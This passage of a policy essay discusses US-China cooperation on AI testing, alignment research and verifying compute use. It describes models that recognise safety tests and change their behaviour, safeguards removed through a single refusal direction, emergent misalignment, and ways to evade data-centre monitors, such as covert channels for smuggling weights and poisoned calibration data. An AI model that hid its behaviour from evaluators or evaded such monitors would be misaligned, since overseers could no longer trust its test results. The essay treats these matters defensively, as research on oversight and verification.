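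The teams could have learned more by running the same 500 items. If the model had failed 40 items in both cities, 10 only in Shanghai and 30 only in London, the failure rates would still be 10 and 14 per cent, but the teams could also look at the 40 items on which their results differed. If the difference were due to chance, those items should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about twice in a thousand tries.

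Even then, the gap must come from the teams' methods, since both tested the same model. To find the difference, each team could mark the answers the other collected. If London's markers found 70 failures in Shanghai's answers, as they did in their own, the markers probably disagree about what counts as a failure. If they found 50, as Shanghai's markers did, the teams probably ran the model differently.

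The teams could prevent much of this confusion by settling their methods beforehand, including the prompts. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a Chinese model on mathematics using a short prompt from the developer with instructions for laying out the answer. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, a bigger effect than the 4-point gap in the example. The teams would also have to run the same version of the model, with the same settings and the same limit on output length.

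The two teams would need written scoring rules, with agreed examples, for answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If one team counted ten unclear answers as failures and the other left them out, their rates would differ by about two percentage points for that reason alone.

The items should be sealed, meaning that nobody can change them after seeing the results and the developer never sees them. Each team could write half. Before the test, they would exchange a digital fingerprint of the complete file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Because the model is open-weight, the teams could then run it on their own computers without showing the developer the questions.

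Finally, the teams should decide how many items to run, which statistical test to use and how large a gap would matter in practice. Otherwise each team could choose the analysis that suited its government. After these steps, a gap would be worth investigating, and close agreement would give each government some reason to trust the other team's next result.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models without needing anyone's permission, because their weights were public. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, so the company could not see CAISI's questions. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

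The tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 show why sealed items matter. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model matching American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. On a public test of fixing software faults, DeepSeek scored 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek's model saw some of the public test questions during training, or because it is worse at rewriting programs in another language.

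To combine such results, CAISI gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates the chance of success as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

It then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher. A single score is convenient, but it hides a model's strengths in particular subjects and depends on which tests the institute includes. CAISI sensibly committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

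Chinese readers still have reasons to be sceptical. They cannot inspect PortBench, which provides some of the strongest evidence against DeepSeek. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's general ability and cyber skills, it also compared the model with non-public versions of American models whose developers had switched off some safeguards. If a Chinese team wrote half of the sealed items, it would have much less reason to suspect that the Americans had chosen questions to make Chinese models look bad.

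Politics makes the suspicion worse. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes CAISI's first such study, in 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. According to NIST, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it showed "American AI dominates". CAISI has since become CAISSI, whose duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The American testers best qualified to work with Shanghai therefore belong to an office whose official purpose would make Chinese participants wary.

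Access is also unequal, because American testers can download leading Chinese models but Chinese testers cannot download the strongest American ones. Washington can therefore test Chinese models alone. The best reason for it to cooperate anyway is that a Chinese developer is more likely to fix a fault if it trusts the people who found it. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested. Only Z.ai, the model's developer, can correct that in the next version before millions of people download it.

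### Unreleased models and cyberattacks

Early access would help with models like Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Foreign testers could have used those two weeks to look for weaknesses that Z.ai had missed. A company cannot take back weights after releasing them, and users who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards.

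But Z.ai would have had to trust visiting testers with a valuable product, and the testers would have had to show Z.ai their best attacks on its safeguards. An American company would probably refuse to offer the same access in return, especially after three American agencies accused Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. A one-sided arrangement might still suit a Chinese company that wanted to reassure foreign customers, but the Chinese government would probably not accept it as a rule for the whole industry.

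In July 2026, Britain's UK AISI and the United States' CAISI jointly tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, a week after the company launched it and a few days before it was due to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two kinds of test.

In ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and tries to build an attack from it. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed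 the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The simulation had no defenders, so it exaggerates how well the model would do against a well-protected company. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run. Cyber scores are also less stable than they look. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it in early July, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24 per cent in the joint assessment later that month. The setup or scoring presumably changed, even though CAISI took part in both tests.

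British and American testers could run these attacks together because their governments are allies. With a Chinese partner, each side would learn which attack methods the other knew and how it got the best performance from a model. Asia Society notes that an American executive order of June 2026 began to create a classified process for evaluating cyber skills, which will make it harder for the officials involved to discuss their work with foreigners. Asia Society also notes that in both countries the people who understand testing best often lack the authority to act on the results.

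Test scores for models that are already public are hardly secret. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that a private firm, Irregular, found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. The two governments could compare scores like this for open-weight models without revealing how they got them. If the scores differed widely, the governments would have to choose between explaining their methods and leaving the disagreement unresolved.

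### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an experiment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did this in 60 per cent of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in nearly 80 per cent, the highest rate. This is therefore as much a problem with American models as with Chinese ones.

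Joint testing does not solve this problem. In the worked example, both teams would get a low failure rate if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Their agreement might then make governments more confident in a wrong result. Comparing the model with a second one, as the Daya Bay physicists compared their detectors, would not reliably remove the error either, because models recognise tests at such different rates.

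Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by using realistic tasks. In the third network exercise, a simulated version of the programming site GitHub did not accept search commands that work on the real one, and some agents wrote that they were in a simulation. Chinese testers would know better than foreigners what a convincing Chinese office or shopping site looks like. The teams could also mix test items with ordinary requests, check the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, and report how often they found any. A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so their count would be a minimum.

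A partner could also submit a model that does not represent what it sells. The partner might add safeguards for the test and remove them afterwards, or hand over a weaker model to hide its progress. Open weights make this harder, because testers can download the same file as everyone else. But CAISI warns, about its own results, that a company's online service may behave differently from the downloaded model, especially in tests of safeguards.

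For a closed model, testers could buy ordinary access through several accounts and run some of the sealed items again. If the results differed greatly from the submitted model's, testers would have good reason to stop trusting the partner's results. A small difference might only reflect an update, unless the company could prove that the tested model was the one it had deployed. Testers would learn nothing this way about a stronger model that the company kept for its own use.

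## Joint alignment and verification research

Joint alignment and verification research teaches a partner more than comparing test scores does, because it produces methods that the partner can use for other purposes. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1960s with the locks on nuclear weapons, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has used that history to work out when a country can safely give safety technology to a rival.

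### Simple and complex technology

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Ding argues that whether rivals can share a safety technology depends heavily on how complex it is. Americans could describe an early permissive action link in general terms and leave Soviet engineers to build their own. Later versions were more closely tied to the warhead's design, so a useful explanation might have revealed how the warhead worked. Engineers also learn complex technology largely by working alongside people who already understand it, and governments rarely allow that unless the scientists on both sides trust each other. This helps explain why Washington refused to give China the same help. RAND draws the related lesson that earlier contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation.

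Some civilian cases fit this pattern. Huaneng could share its carbon capture costs as data, but Chinese influenza scientists spent up to 18 months in Atlanta learning laboratory methods.

How much hands-on help a method requires also depends on who is learning it. Chinese AI engineers could often rebuild a method from a short description, so AI safety methods should need less personal contact than Ding's theory suggests for complex technology. For the same reason, a company that shared only the general idea of a method probably could not keep the details secret.

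### Four kinds of alignment research

Theoretical research is the easiest kind to share. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Researchers hope that people can spot a bad argument even when they could not have found the answer themselves. Partners working on such ideas exchange definitions, proofs and criticism, which they would normally publish anyway, and everyone gains about equally. However, a proof about an idealised debater may not hold for a real model.

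Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. This requires the model's parameters, which open-weight models provide. In 2024 a team led from Fudan University released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 small networks that break down the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into features that people can examine. The team didn't need access to Meta's offices or unpublished work, and American researchers could use the results immediately.

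Interpretability research also has harmful uses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models, including Chinese ones, and found that removing one pattern from each model's internal activity largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests. This finding helps developers understand why safeguards are fragile, but attackers can also use it to remove them. Partners should agree on how to handle such results before they begin.

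Studies of how misbehaviour arises are cheap when the models are small. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that models trained to write insecure computer code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reported the same effect in much smaller models, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters. A university in either country can repeat such an experiment on ordinary equipment. The partners would share training data and the misbehaving model, which is too weak to do much damage. If the findings also hold for their largest models, developers in both countries would learn what kinds of data to avoid.

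Training methods are the hardest to share because many of them also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bucknall and colleagues use as their example, shows why. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to give each answer a score, r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

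The formula has the same form as the one CAISI uses to estimate whether a model will complete a task. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly, while limiting how far it drifts from its original behaviour. This procedure is not specific to safety. It should make the chatbot more honest if the raters reward honesty, or a better programmer if they reward working code.

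The gain in usefulness can be large. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Such a method would be very attractive to developers short of computing power, as Chinese companies have been under American chip controls.

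An unpublished improvement would mostly benefit whichever partner was behind, which would not always be the Chinese one. The paper Bucknall and colleagues cite on this overlap, *Safe RLHF* (2023), came from Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University. Dai's team trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then made the chatbot as helpful as they could within a limit on harm. They published the method, so American developers can use it too.

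Officials could ask whether a developer with no interest in safety would still want a given method. If so, they should treat the method as capability research. The partners should then probably work only with versions already public, because contracts rarely led companies in the clean energy center to share more.

### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Verification research avoids much of this overlap, because a better way to measure how much computing power someone used does not make anyone's model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues note that at an unofficial dialogue in Venice, Western and Chinese scientists proposed cooperating on verification.

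An operator might claim that a group of chips is used only to answer users' questions, not to train new models. Inspectors could check this by measuring the chips' electricity use or sampling the data they send out. A developer might claim to have trained a model on a particular dataset. Inspectors could choose stretches of the training at random, rerun them with the declared data, and see whether the model's parameters changed as the developer had recorded. To check a claim that a data centre is running the same model that passed a safety test, inspectors could give the tested model some of the questions recorded at the data centre and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

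Inspectors can't rerun anything without the model, which its owner will not want them to see. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes running the check privately in a separate data centre that both countries have inspected. Inspectors could then learn whether the claim was true without seeing the model.

### How one scheme would work

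Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how inspectors could check that a data centre is not secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. The scheme has five steps:

1. The operator seals the data centre so that all data entering or leaving it must pass through a gateway device.
2. The gateway overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data with random numbers, because the operator could otherwise hide messages there. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.
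3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder to send a coded message through their timing.
4. The gateway calculates a digital fingerprint of the contents and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors. A piece of optical equipment gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaking out.
5. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The operator must send the original data to the trusted data centre, which checks that it matches the fingerprints and reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same results.

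The inspectors do not have to check everything. If a share p of the records is false and they check k records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will expose the operator about 96 per cent of the time. The number of checks does not depend on how busy the data centre is, so checking remains manageable even at the largest sites.

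The main weakness is that a model's ordinary answers could carry hidden information. Two runs of the same model can differ slightly, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use these to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator who controlled every answer could smuggle a very large model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips in under three days this way. The solution is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released software in 2026 that does this, apparently with little loss of speed. The software is a useful part of an inspection system, though DeepSeek probably didn't intend it to be.

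The scheme also does not stop an operator from doing secret work inside the building and keeping the results there. Detecting that would require other measurements.

### What exists in 2026

In 2025, verification was still mostly at the planning stage. Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify rules on the use of data centres but could probably do so within a few years with serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposed six largely independent layers of checks. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues thought cheats could probably get around the technical layers until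 research had advanced considerably. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Some of the technology has since been tested in the laboratory. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip, recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering requests, and set up software to flag anything that looked different. When training was disguised by alternating it with permitted work, the software caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

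This result is encouraging because the software had never seen an example of cheating. Some earlier detectors did much worse when operators used tricks their designers had not anticipated. But Kimpson used a single chip and a tiny model, and did not test the software against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise. A data centre with thousands of chips doing many jobs will be harder to monitor.

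The gateway is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device, but they simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single typical data-centre link. They expected a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the most relevant existing version of security features inside chips did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, whereas the largest training runs use thousands.

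Larger pilots are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's plan to intercept the traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and rerun the work to check it. Amodo builds this equipment and hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, so its optimism is not independent evidence. Lucid Computing has set up a site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. None of these projects appears to have a Chinese partner.

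Even with good equipment in place, a determined government could train models at sites it had not declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of ability and can combine several small sites for one training run. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller data centres as the technology improved.

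### Flaws that a partner might plant

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could secretly build a weakness into a joint verification tool and later use it to pretend to comply. Kimpson's experiment with a monitor for detecting training shows how little tampering this could take. The monitor's alarm threshold came from 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. After Kimpson added 18 recordings of training, the monitor completely missed one disguised form of training and raised no alarm on permitted work. It still caught nearly all undisguised training, so a routine check would not have exposed the problem. An operator who could tamper with 90 seconds of recordings could therefore hide that form of training from the monitor.

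Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This is a good approach for software, because neither government has to trust the other's engineers. But an intelligence service that found a flaw might keep it for later use instead of reporting it. Open code also cannot protect the recordings that Kimpson's method relies on, so inspectors would have to control the chip while making them.

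Hardware is even harder to verify, because a chip may not match its published design. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways to detect tampering during design and manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by not requiring a processor that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own components and watches the signals from the other side's components.

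Ding's argument raises a problem for verification. The equipment is complex, so engineers from the two countries would have to work on it together, but the data centres it is meant for contain many secrets. The engineers could begin with a rack of ordinary chips in a third country, running an open-weight model. Each team would try to cheat while the other tried to catch it. They would learn about each other's methods of evasion but nothing about a real data centre. American engineers would still need to check whether export rules allowed them to show the equipment to Chinese colleagues.

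Such work would benefit both countries only if they might one day want an agreement that would need verifying. Some AI researchers already want that option. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, which they said the world lacked, according to Fortune (2026).

### Shared protocols

Partners could also write protocols together, which need little exchange of technology but can still settle practical questions.

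One example is safety frameworks, in which companies set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what they would do if a model had them. Developers in both countries have written frameworks or made similar commitments. Bucknall and colleagues cite a set of commitments from a Chinese government think tank, and 17 companies signed them in the first round. American and Chinese specialists could take an imaginary test result, such as a model that can plan most of a cyberattack on a power station, and compare what each company's framework would require. This would expose vague promises without revealing anything about a real model.

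Specialists could also draft the definition of an AI incident that the September 2026 agreement lacks. They could start by classifying public incidents, including the escape of OpenAI's agents, and deciding how serious an event must be to count. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

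Standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft are probably the closest AI equivalent to permissive action links. Both governments would be safer if criminals could not steal a dangerous model from either country. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on encryption for large models and on ways for outsiders to confirm, without seeing the parameters, that a company's security is adequate. Countries already agree on international standards for cryptographic equipment while keeping their own defences secret.

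Many leading Chinese developers publicly release their models' parameters, so a security standard would matter only for the models they hold back, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Better security would also make it harder for each country's spies to steal the other's models, which neither government is likely to welcome.

Protocols are more likely to become political than research is, because a standard can favour one country's companies. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Chinese officials making foreign firms follow telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had largely shaped, though they consider such abuse unusual. The risk is smaller for a definition of an incident than for a standard that specifies particular security equipment, which companies sell.

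### Is publication enough?

Chinese and Western researchers already write about alignment and verification together without a formal programme. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) has authors from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory alongside Western ones such as Joshua Clymer of the American group Redwood Research. It starts from the scientists' red line on AI systems improving themselves and proposes four safeguards for companies that use AI agents to do their research, including tools that detect agents misusing the company's computers.

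*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), whose authors include Tianyi Qiu of Peking University and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington, is closer to an experiment. It examines whether chatbots entrench people's beliefs by learning them from users and repeating them back. Using simulations and real conversations, the team found that the variety of ideas in the conversations dropped after new versions of GPT appeared. This fits the hypothesis, though changes in who used the chatbot, or what for, might also explain some of the drop.

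In November 2026, a group that included Ding, Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past cooperation to checking compliance with AI agreements. They argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks. The paper is further evidence that specialists can discuss the subject together, but it is not a joint technical test.

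These papers support the objection that a formal government programme may add only paperwork and political attention if researchers can already read each other's work, download each other's models and publish together. The nuclear laboratories' experience shows how much harm that attention can do. The objection is largely right for theory, small-model studies and most interpretability research. Governments could help such work more by leaving it alone than by organising it, but new American grant rules could interfere with it.

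Publication is much less useful when both governments have to rely on the same equipment. Chinese officials are unlikely to trust a monitor that only Americans and Britons have tried to break, even if the code is public, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese one. Each side's engineers would need to have built parts of it, attacked it and seen how it fails. Papers also tend to leave out the practical knowledge that Ding considers essential for complex technology, such as which sensor readings to distrust or how to tell a fault from an attempt to cheat.

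A programme to develop such a monitor could start with a few engineers and a rack of chips, on as small a scale as the nuclear exchanges began. Waiting for a treaty would be risky, because the equipment will probably take years to develop and negotiators can only use methods that already work.
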